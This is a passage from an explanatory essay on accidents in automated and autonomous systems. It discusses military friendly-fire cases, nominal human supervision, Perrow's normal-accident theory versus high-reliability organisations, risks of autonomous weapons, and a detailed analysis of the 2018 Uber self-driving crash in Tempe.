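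| Relevant training | Little on false alarms | Rote drills | Little time with the strike group |

In each case a crew expecting missiles received bad identification data and had little else to check it against. Automation played the most direct role in the 2003 F/A-18 case, because the launcher fired without anyone deciding to shoot. In the other two cases people made that decision, but they relied on information that machines had assembled.

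A more recent case may have little to do with automated defences. On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15Es. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the shootdown to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* (2026) reports that a Kuwaiti fighter is suspected. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace at the time, so expectation may again have contributed.

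### Signs that supervision is nominal

An organisation can say that a person approves every decision even when that person has almost no chance of catching a mistake. Hawley complains that the US military required little more than someone sitting at the console for "positive human control". Several signs can reveal this kind of supervision.

A supervisor may miss errors because there is too little time to check for them. Someone who handles 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than 29 seconds for each, so if a proper check takes five minutes, they can't be doing it every time. In 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing Israeli intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target recommended by Lavender, software that marked suspected militants. They mainly confirmed that the target was male, although they understood the software to be wrong about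 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officers' account is right, the check could hardly have caught men wrongly marked as militants.

Near-total approval is another sign, but it has to be compared with the machine's error rate. Even if every rejection is correct, supervisors can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject:

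largest possible share caught = share of outputs rejected ÷ machine error rate

If a machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and supervisors approve 99.5 per cent of its outputs, they catch at most a tenth of its errors (0.5 ÷ 5). If it is wrong in 0.1 per cent of cases, an approval rate of 99.9 per cent could mean that they catch every error. The error rate has to come from a separate investigation of a sample of cases, because the supervisors' rejections don't include the errors they missed.

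Supervision is also weak when the person has no independent information. MIT Technology Review reports that a Patriot operator sees the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. Looking longer at a missile icon won't show that the computer has misclassified an aircraft. To catch that error, the operator needs the track's speed and height, a list of friendly flights, or someone at another radar. Even a person who is asked directly can get the answer wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant did with the school bus.

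A more direct test is to insert known errors and count how many the supervisors stop. Airport security services do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. If supervisors stop 40 of 100 inserted errors, they would probably stop between 30 and 50 per cent of real errors, provided the inserted errors resemble real ones. The test should also include correct outputs, to measure how often supervisors overrule them. Tests of autonomous weapons belong in a simulator. Bainbridge warns against making a working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

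### What improves it

Training with failures has some experimental support. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that those who had experienced rare automation failures in training checked the machine's advice more thoroughly. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that the Army didn't substantially lengthen the training, and that crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when events didn't follow the script. Routine postings also moved people out of the job before they became proficient.

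Operators also need regular practice at doing the work themselves. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator sessions where that is impractical. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control. Switching may have helped the operators maintain their skills, though the managers presumably saw it as a discipline problem.

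Engineers can make failures easier to see. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems "fail obviously", since a computer that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is too late. On the *Gettysburg*, a clear warning that the IFF was unreliable would have given the crew a reason to distrust an "unknown" label. The Navy found the same software problem on other ships and has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system they share. It also began 15 training initiatives. These are sensible responses to the causes investigators found, but the spending does not show that crews now catch more errors.

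Requiring approval from someone with a wider view can prevent wrong shots, but it takes time. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire without approval, even in self-defence. Patriots fired no more missiles in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles arrived either, so the rule went untested. Hawley thinks approval would often have come too late to stop a missile. In a mass missile attack, a person who insisted on checking every shot might let more missiles through than the automation would.

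Bainbridge advises relying on an automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, whatever it costs to make that response reliable. If engineers can't make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge would not build the system. An army facing ballistic missiles may not feel free to make that choice, but it can limit automatic fire to the places and times where it expects such missiles and no friendly aircraft.

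## Judging whether a system's design makes accidents inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that better training, clearer warnings and stricter rules would never make some systems safe enough. He had given no thought to industrial accidents until a US government commission asked for his help investigating the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. The resulting book, *Normal Accidents* (1984), is still the usual starting point for people who argue that autonomous weapons will eventually fail badly.

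### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated part of the plant and shut off two pumps in the cooling system. Emergency pumps started automatically, but someone had left their valves closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. The reactor shut itself down, but its core was still hot. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened as designed to let off steam, but then stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve had closed.

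All this took 13 seconds. Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Meanwhile, they cut back the emergency cooling water because a gauge made the system appear too full. Part of the core melted. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

Perrow blamed the design more than the operators, and singled out two of its properties. *Interactive complexity* means parts can affect each other outside the normal sequence of operation, in ways people don't expect or can't see. Nobody watching the pumps would have thought to check that seal. *Tight coupling* means there is no slack between parts, so a failure in one quickly forces a change in the next. A hot core must be cooled even if engineers haven't yet worked out which gauges are accurate.

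A system can have one property without the other:

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, linear interactions | Most factories, post offices | Dams, railways |
| Complex interactions | Universities, research firms | Nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants |

Perrow notes that universities value unexpected interactions and usually have weeks to sort out any that cause trouble. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and these properties require opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling requires central control because there is no time for discussion, while complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement. Perrow doubts that any organisation can do both.

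Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. The relief valve that failed at Three Mile Island was a safety device. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact, and adding one monitor creates another 100. Someone has to work out which of those pairs matter, even though most never will.

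### What "inevitable" means

Perrow did not mean that such accidents are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," the book explains. If a system has a constant probability p of a major accident each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a system has the same nonzero chance of an accident each year, independent of other years, the chance of at least one accident approaches certainty as the years pass. If the annual chance is one in 100, the chance over a century is about 63 per cent. If it is one in 10,000, the chance over a century is about 1 per cent. An accident is "inevitable" in both systems given enough time, but a regulator would treat them very differently.

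The formula also assumes that p stays the same. If engineers could halve it every year, starting from one in 100, the total chance of an accident would stay below 2 per cent however long the system ran. Perrow's theory therefore depends on the stronger claim that further effort can't push the risk in complex, tightly coupled systems below a certain level. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, describes a major accident as becoming more probable over time whatever steps people take. The total chance does rise over many years, but the chance in any one year can still fall a long way.

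### Organisations that seldom fail

The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin observed US aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. Organisations like these became known as *high-reliability organisations*. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick developed the researchers' ideas further.

An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands jets on a crowded deck, and many of its members are young and soon move on. The researchers found that rank governed routine work, but when the pace rose, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Air traffic controllers would gather behind a busy colleague and watch for conflicts the colleague might miss. In one well-known story, a sailor on the USS *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a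 jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent the planes already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended the sailor at a ceremony the next day.

If these accounts are right, an organisation can combine central control with local judgement by switching between them. Perrow argued in the book that better organisation and equipment had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. If so, its good record doesn't contradict the theory. Leveson and colleagues add that the carriers were not in combat, so safety had less competition from other goals. A captain under attack can't send aircraft away while the crew looks for a missing spanner.

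The US Navy's submarines provide harder evidence that organisation matters. Scharre reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. After losing the USS *Thresher* in 1963, it introduced SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. It then lost only one more submarine by 2003, which SUBSAFE had not certified, compared with the 13 or so it would have lost at the old rate. Submarines improved in other ways too, so SUBSAFE doesn't explain the whole drop, but if some risk is unavoidable, it is clearly far below the 1963 rate.

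### Sagan's nuclear near misses

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in the archives, several of which began with a safety measure. The record had looked like a hard test for Perrow's theory because no weapon had ever detonated by accident.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway with flashing headlights to stop them. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule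 in Greenland. The bomber was there to check whether the radar was still intact if communications failed. Had it hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in an attack.

Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Secrecy and fear of blame had also kept the military from learning as a high-reliability organisation should. In 1979 a training tape in a computer at a US warning command made officers think a Soviet attack was under way. Less than a year later, a faulty chip there produced a false report of 2,200 missiles.

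Defenders of the high-reliability school could point out that each time somebody or something caught the error. A near miss is evidence both that the system failed and that its safeguards worked, so counting near misses can't show whether accidents are inevitable. The absence of an accidental nuclear war can't show this either. By the rule of three, the 77 years since the first Soviet bomb test rule out a constant risk above about 4 per cent a year. At 4 per cent, an accidental war would have an even chance of happening within 17 years, so the record is consistent with either a very safe system or a dangerous one.

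### Could anything refute Perrow?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, argued in 1999 that Perrow had given no clear way to measure complexity or coupling, and that the theory explained only a small class of accidents. He later questioned whether Three Mile Island belonged to that class. In 1977, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators had cut back the emergency water, as happened with the same kind of valve at Three Mile Island in 1979. Engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had written memos urging new instructions for all such plants, but the instructions never reached Three Mile Island. The exact sequence of events in 1979 may have been impossible to predict, but the most dangerous part had already happened at Davis-Besse.

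Leveson and colleagues object that the chart classifies whole industries, although two nuclear plants can differ greatly in how their parts interact. The theory is also hard to refute without agreed measurements. If a complex system runs for decades without an accident, a supporter can answer that it hasn't run for long enough or was less complex than it looked. If bad management causes an accident, the supporter can say it wasn't a normal accident. Perrow excluded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* from the theory because managers had overridden engineers' warnings, but Scharre lists it as an example of a normal accident.

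These objections are convincing against judging a whole industry, but less so against using the two properties to examine a particular design. An engineer can measure how many seconds pass between a fault and the harm it causes, or test whether one power failure disables both a sensor and its backup. These answers are more useful than a label that fits every outcome because they can be proved wrong.

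### Why airliners are hard to copy

Airliners are in the same category as nuclear plants, but fatal crashes have become very rare. The sociologist John Downer explains why in *Rational Accidents* (2023). No manufacturer can test a new airliner long enough to prove it safe, so the industry relies on the service records of earlier airliners. Investigators spend years studying each crash, and manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of a new model resembles aircraft that have flown millions of times.

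In 1988, for example, part of the fuselage roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, killing a flight attendant. Small fatigue cracks had joined up in a way that engineers had believed the structure would resist. Downer calls this an *epistemic accident*, one caused by a reasonable engineering belief that turns out to be false. Such an accident could happen to a fairly simple structure, so removing complexity would not prevent them all. But unlike the chance combinations of failures that Perrow describes, a false belief tends to cause the same failure again, so correcting it makes later aircraft safer. After the Aloha accident, regulators changed how airlines inspected ageing jets.

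Learning from crashes requires many similar machines, heavy use, designs that change little, and a public that tolerates the crashes. The world has only a few hundred power reactors, of several designs, and meltdowns are not an acceptable way to learn about them. The MCAS crashes showed what can happen when an aircraft manufacturer changes a familiar design more than it realises. Waymo's cars are used heavily and most of their crashes are minor, but the company changes their software often. A weapon that an army stores for years and fires for a few days meets almost none of these conditions.

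### Autonomous weapons

Scharre applied Perrow's theory to weapons by asking how much harm one could do before a person stopped it. The answer depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the failure continues. Four ways of attacking a radar, two of them hypothetical, could all use the same sensor and targeting software:

| Weapon | Who approves each target | Time in the air | If the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones |
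|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person | 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, then the operator can stop firing |
| Harpy loitering munition | Nobody | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each munition already launched |
| Drone that asks permission | A person | Hours | A person can refuse the target, or stop after one mistake |
| Fully autonomous drone | Nobody | Hours | Wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

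The software's error rate could be the same in every row. Scharre compares the person who approves each target to a circuit breaker, because the approval stops one failure from leading straight to the next. This approval loosens the coupling even if the person is no better than the machine at recognising radars. But someone who approves every target automatically provides no slack, as the Patriot's shootdown of a Tornado showed.

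Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argues that many AI systems are more prone to normal accidents than nuclear plants, because their workings are hard to inspect, they act fast, and competition pushes developers to release them early. Organisations may also not know what a near miss looks like, and would then lack the warnings they need to learn. Maas allows two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. A sentencing algorithm can be badly biased, but courts act on it slowly enough for someone to notice. In healthcare and transport, everyone involved has an interest in safety and a reason to share what they learn.

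In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a CNA report, Lewis (2018) rates the most commonly feared risks of autonomous weapons as low. Lewis points out that no weapon acts entirely alone. After years of development and testing, commanders plan the operation, set rules of engagement and choose where to use the weapon. An army could adjust any of these steps to compensate for a weapon's known weaknesses, much as NATO forces did in Afghanistan to reduce civilian casualties.

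This is a good answer to people who fear that a machine will start a war on its own, but a weaker one to Scharre. The Patriots of 2003 also operated within rules, plans and years of testing. Lewis's own list of risks includes fewer chances to communicate, no operator to override a mistake, and software that behaves differently in use than it did in tests. The first two reduce slack, and the third makes interactions harder to foresee. CNA (2017) had already warned that the Pentagon underestimated how unpredictable autonomous systems were. Lewis also assumed that AI would remain narrow for a long time, which is much less safe to assume now that one model can do many kinds of professional work.

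### Ding's rival explanation

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks that both schools start their analysis too late. *Machine Failing* traces military software accidents to procurement, often years before anyone uses the system. Under the waterfall model, the military sets its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will operate it see it only near the end. By then a confusing display or a known hazard is expensive to fix. Ding argues that the Patriot failure at Dhahran was not a normal accident, since specialists understood the fault and had already written the correction.

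In July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had used similar equipment in Vietnam, told Ding that in the 1970s he had pressed for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The managers refused, partly for fair reasons such as limited screen space. Sailors therefore had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on paper during combat. The Navy met with the designers about the written requirements only once, for a few hours.

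Another explanation is closer to Perrow's. Aegis may have reassigned the airliner's track number to a US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land far away, so sailors who asked about the airliner got the other aircraft's height. Ding replies that designers knew such reassignments were risky and should have included an alert. That is fair if they did know, but Perrow claimed that nobody can list all the necessary alerts beforehand, even though after almost any accident someone can name the one that would have prevented it.

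The collision of the USS *John S. McCain* in 2017 is a stronger case for Ding. The ship's touch-screen controls let sailors at different stations take over the steering and the propellers separately, which caused confusion about who controlled what. The Navy had not consulted its own human-factors specialists when it modernised the system, and crews it surveyed after the accident overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. The case also counts against a simple version of high-reliability theory, because an experienced officer's departure from normal procedure made the ship less safe. The captain had got used to running the system in a backup mode that removed safeguards, partly because some of the system's automated functions were hard to understand.

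For contrast, Ding describes the software that planned flights for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which evacuated more than 120,000 people. An Air Force team called Kessel Run had developed the software in short cycles with its users. When the number of flights overwhelmed it, the team used feedback from the airlift's planners to fix the problem within 12 hours.

Ding accepts that one successful mission is limited evidence and that the accidents had several overlapping causes. Three accidents under one method and one success under another also can't show how much the method affects the accident rate, because many waterfall projects never cause a fatal accident. Still, the other theories take a system's complexity and tight coupling as given, while Ding points out that a contractor's choices help determine both before operators receive the system.

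Ding's advice can conflict with Downer's, since Ding favours software that changes quickly and Downer credits slow change with making airliners reliable. One way to reconcile them is to change designs freely while users try them out, then slow down once a mistake could kill someone. Ding also doubts that continuous updates suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

### Does learned software change the argument?

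Programmers write ordinary software line by line. Scharre cites rates of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines for rigorously tested code, which would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors in the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines. But when an error causes trouble, an engineer can usually find the line and correct it. A neural network learns its behaviour from examples, and no particular line determines how it will classify a van with a ladder on its roof. Scharre describes an experiment in which networks classified static-like patterns as animals with over 99.6 per cent confidence. A person supervising such a system would struggle to predict where it will fail.

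This strengthens Perrow's argument about complexity. It also makes it harder to use the methods that improved aviation safety, because retraining a system to correct one mistake can change its behaviour in other situations.

Learned software can also reduce some risks. Rule-based systems often fail in situations their programmers did not cover, and a network trained on varied examples may cope with them. Engineers can run the same network through millions of simulated cases, which no one could do with a power station. Maas suggests that AI might eventually recognise the signs of failure in other AI systems, though such a monitor would be one more part that could fail.

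Using a learned component also doesn't determine how tightly coupled a system is. The same network could recommend targets to analysts who have a day to check them, or it could fire a weapon within a second. Engineers may never be able to fully describe what a network will do, but they can decide how much the system does before someone checks. An assessor who can't establish how a learned component behaves should therefore require more slack around it.

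### Questions to ask of a system

An assessor can put the same questions to a small delivery robot on a pavement and to two opposing swarms of armed drones:

| Question | Delivery robot | Opposing swarms |
|---|---|---|
| Can one event disable several safeguards? | Yes, if the camera and the brakes share a power supply, but engineers can test for it | Yes. Jamming may cut navigation, video and the order to return |
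| How long do people have to intervene? | Usually minutes after it stops, but only seconds on a road | Perhaps a second or two |
| Is there a safe state? | Stopping, except on a road or railway crossing | Often none. A drone that holds fire may be destroyed |
| Can engineers test everything that interacts? | Mostly, in the streets where it will work | No. The enemy keeps its software secret |
| How much harm can follow one mistake? | Usually a minor injury, at worst a death | Attacks until the drones run out of weapons, and possibly a wider war |
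| Can people learn from near misses? | Yes. The robot survives with its records | Poorly. Drones are destroyed and armies keep secrets |

The robot is fairly complex but loosely coupled. It will still have accidents, and someone could trip over it, but Perrow's theory gives little reason to expect a disaster. The assessor should judge the system again if the company wants to run 1,000 robots from one server, because an outage could then strand many of them on crossings at once.

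For the swarms, the most important quantity may be the number of further shots each shot provokes. Suppose one drone fires by mistake, and the software on both sides answers every shot with an average of r shots. If r is below 1, the exchange dies out after an expected total of 1/(1 − r) shots, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 2 and each reply takes two seconds, the tenth round, 20 seconds after the mistake, contains 1,024 shots. A commander who needs 30 seconds to understand the exchange will be too late. Making the first mistake rarer would help, but keeping r well below 1 would limit the damage when mistakes still happen.

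Neither army can calculate r by itself, because r depends on the other's software. EFF, the digital-rights group, considers such interactions impossible to model. Stock exchanges face a similar problem with competing trading programs. In May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes, and regulators then adopted automatic halts in trading. Scharre points out that no one can call a halt in a war. Each army would have to build automatic halts into its own weapons, such as a limit on how many shots a swarm can fire before a person authorises more. It would also have to accept that an enemy who knows the limit may exploit it.

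Perrow weighed a system's potential for catastrophe against what would be lost without it. By that test, a city could reasonably tolerate the robots and keep improving them. An army would need a very strong reason to release a swarm that can return fire without limit, particularly if drones that wait for permission could do most of the same work.

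## Investigating an accident

An assessor asks about safeguards and slack before anything has gone wrong. After an accident, investigators must find out which safeguards failed and why, often using records that belong to the company or army that ran the system. They generally proceed in this order:

1. Preserve the logs, the physical evidence and the exact software version.
2. Rebuild the timeline.
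3. Reproduce the machine's decision.
4. Identify the safeguards that should have prevented the harm.
5. Trace the decisions in the organisation that weakened those safeguards.
6. Recommend changes.

The first step is the most urgent, because nobody can reproduce a decision made by software that the company has since overwritten.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. A safety driver was behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the crash, from the car's sensors to the role of the federal regulator.

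### Preserving and checking the evidence

Investigators identified the car's software version, which Uber's other Volvos were also running. Uber gave them the sensor data and a playback of the crash. Volvo's factory-fitted modules had separately recorded the car's movements around the time of the impact, and their figures matched Uber's. But only Uber's data showed how the software had classified Herzberg.

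The safety driver told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. Records the police obtained from streaming companies showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. The cabin camera showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

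Recordings can also mislead. In the video from the front of the car, Herzberg appears out of the darkness about two seconds before the impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, police drove the same car along the road at the same hour. The officer at the wheel could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away, nearly twice the distance at which the software had first detected Herzberg.

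### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected her. It also had lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software predicts will stay still |
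| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between vehicle and unknown object several times |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | She becomes an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane, and the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She becomes a bicycle in the car's path, and the software suppresses braking for one second |
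| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | The safety driver turns the wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

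Uber had added the one-second suppression because false alarms could make the car brake hard for no reason. The pause gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the pause began. If the software could no longer avoid a crash when the pause ended, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

The pause mattered much less than the four seconds of wrong predictions before it, and removing the pause alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking would have taken up to 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to develop, and only 1.2 seconds remained. By a rough calculation, the car would have reached her about a tenth of a second later without the pause. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of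 Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, cites a police estimate that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car, which would take about half a second at an ordinary pace.

### Testing what would have prevented it

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that system on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo stood to benefit from this result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

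Uber also ran a simulation and found that its September 2018 software would have recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and prevented the crash. This is weaker evidence of safety, because Uber's engineers had six months to improve the software and knew exactly which crash it had to avoid.

The NTSB also estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

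### Safeguards and the organisation behind them

Uber disabled Volvo's braking system because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system would take priority, which shows that the conflict could have been solved earlier.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. A new tablet had simplified the second person's job of recording unusual events, and having one person per car let Uber run more cars. That person had to do both jobs, with nobody beside them to notice if they stopped watching the road.

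Uber had cameras in the cabins. Supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, but checks between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Its managers therefore knew that operators sometimes used phones, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. Uber also trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely, but its software did not account for them.

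The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management. Macrae, who also used company documents and press reports, adds that Uber could put new software on public roads before the software had passed a defined set of track tests, and that operators could not halt testing over a safety concern.

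Arizona did not review companies' safety plans before they tested cars with a person inside. The federal regulator, NHTSA, asked developers for safety reports but did not require or evaluate them. By November 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held testing permits in California alone.

NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports mandatory and evaluate them, and that Arizona require an application and have experts review it. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same. It also recommended that Uber finish building a safety management system. NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations. Uber expected to finish the system by 2024, but agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division.

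### Three explanations of one crash

In *chain-of-events analysis*, investigators arrange events in order and look for one whose removal would have prevented the harm. In Tempe, the driver looked down, did not see Herzberg and did not brake. The NTSB's finding of probable cause also begins with the driver's failure to monitor the road because of her phone. It lists Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lack of oversight.

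This method is good for establishing what happened, but it tends to focus attention on the last person who could have intervened. An analyst who stops there would recommend a more careful driver, but the next driver would face the same long, uneventful shifts.

The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The holes can be *active failures*, such as a driver looking away, or *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that may have existed for months. On this view, Uber had removed two slices, Volvo's braking and the second operator, and left large holes in others, so a single lapse by the driver was enough to cause the accident.

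Investigators who use Reason's model look at managers as well as drivers, but they can miss how one defence affects another. Uber's braking rules relied on an attentive driver, but the car usually drove well, which encouraged the driver to stop paying attention. Slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, describe the Swiss cheese model as another version of the chain-of-events model. This is a little unfair to Reason, since an analyst can trace latent conditions well beyond the immediate sequence of events, though the image of slices with holes does encourage people to patch individual holes.

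CAST, the accident-analysis counterpart of Leveson's STPA, treats an accident as a failure to control a hazard. Analysts identify everyone who had some control over the hazard and ask what each was responsible for, what they did that was unsafe, what they wrongly believed, and what circumstances made their actions seem sensible.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* applies these questions to Comair Flight 5191, which tried to take off from the wrong runway, one that was too short, in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The pilots had broken a rule against unnecessary conversation and failed to check their heading. But their airport chart was also out of date because of construction. The airport authority believed notices about such changes were enough, but the airline had not passed one on to the pilots. The only controller was tired and doing two jobs.

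Applied to the facts NTSB collected in Tempe, the method gives something like this:

| Who had some control | What they did | Why it may have seemed reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Watched a programme instead of the road | She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode |
| Uber's engineers | Delayed and limited emergency braking | The software raised false alarms, and a person was there to intervene |
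| Uber's managers | Removed the second operator and seldom checked videos | The tablet had made the job simpler |
| City of Tempe | Laid decorative brick on the median that looked like a path | Signs told pedestrians to use the crosswalk |
| Arizona | Did not review Uber's safety plan | A person in the car had to obey existing traffic law |
| NHTSA | Left safety reports voluntary | It did not want to obstruct a new technology |

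The conclusion from CAST is that Uber relied on the driver to control hazards its software could not handle, without checking whether she was doing so. Retraining her would have changed little. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that detect inattention and alert both the driver and a supervisor, and these address the problem better.

The method's weakness is that it has no natural stopping point and doesn't weight the factors it lists. The brick path and the missing second operator each get a row, although one probably mattered far more than the other. Asking why each action seemed reasonable at the time protects investigators from hindsight bias, but it can also make a reckless choice look ordinary.

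In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues tried eight methods on the Uber crash. Only CAST and AcciMap, which maps contributing factors from equipment up to government policy, covered every level of the system. They recommended AcciMap, but they took many of their criteria from its creator, the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, and they themselves judged how practical each method was. They also worried that different analysts using AcciMap might reach different results. Their comparison supports looking beyond the driver more strongly than it supports choosing AcciMap over CAST.

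### The prosecution

In March 2019, the Arizona county attorney handling the case found no basis for charging Uber with a crime, eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation.

The driver's conviction is compatible with all three explanations of the crash. She had broken a clear rule, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided hitting Herzberg. The outcome is still uncomfortable because only the driver, who had the least power over the design of the test, received a criminal punishment. A company's poor safety management may contribute to a death without meeting the legal definition of a crime.

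### Why safety investigators avoid blame

Under the NTSB's rules, its investigations are fact-finding proceedings that do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Companies and witnesses have less reason to hide mistakes if investigators are not building a case against them. Investigators can also recommend a change without proving negligence. After the crash, Tempe replaced its brick path with rocks, and no one had to show that laying the bricks had been wrongful.

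Finding the cause of an accident is not completely separate from assigning blame. Most people who read that the probable cause was a driver's failure to watch the road will think the board blamed the driver. One board member, Bruce Landsberg, wrote separately that the crash was "predictable and avoidable" and criticised Uber, NHTSA, the driver and Herzberg.

Victims bear much of the cost of proving what caused an accident. US law bars anyone suing for damages from using NTSB's report as evidence. NTSB's regulations allow litigants to use the investigators' separate factual reports, but families still have to pay lawyers and experts to establish causes that NTSB has already analysed. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were parties to the Tempe investigation, a role Herzberg's family did not have. Her husband and daughter settled with Uber within two weeks of her death, before NTSB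 had published any findings.

Abolishing the separation between safety investigations and court cases would be a mistake, because candid witnesses help prevent future accidents. But governments could give families earlier access to factual records and pay for independent experts, without making the investigation board's conclusions binding in court.

### When the operator controls the evidence

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

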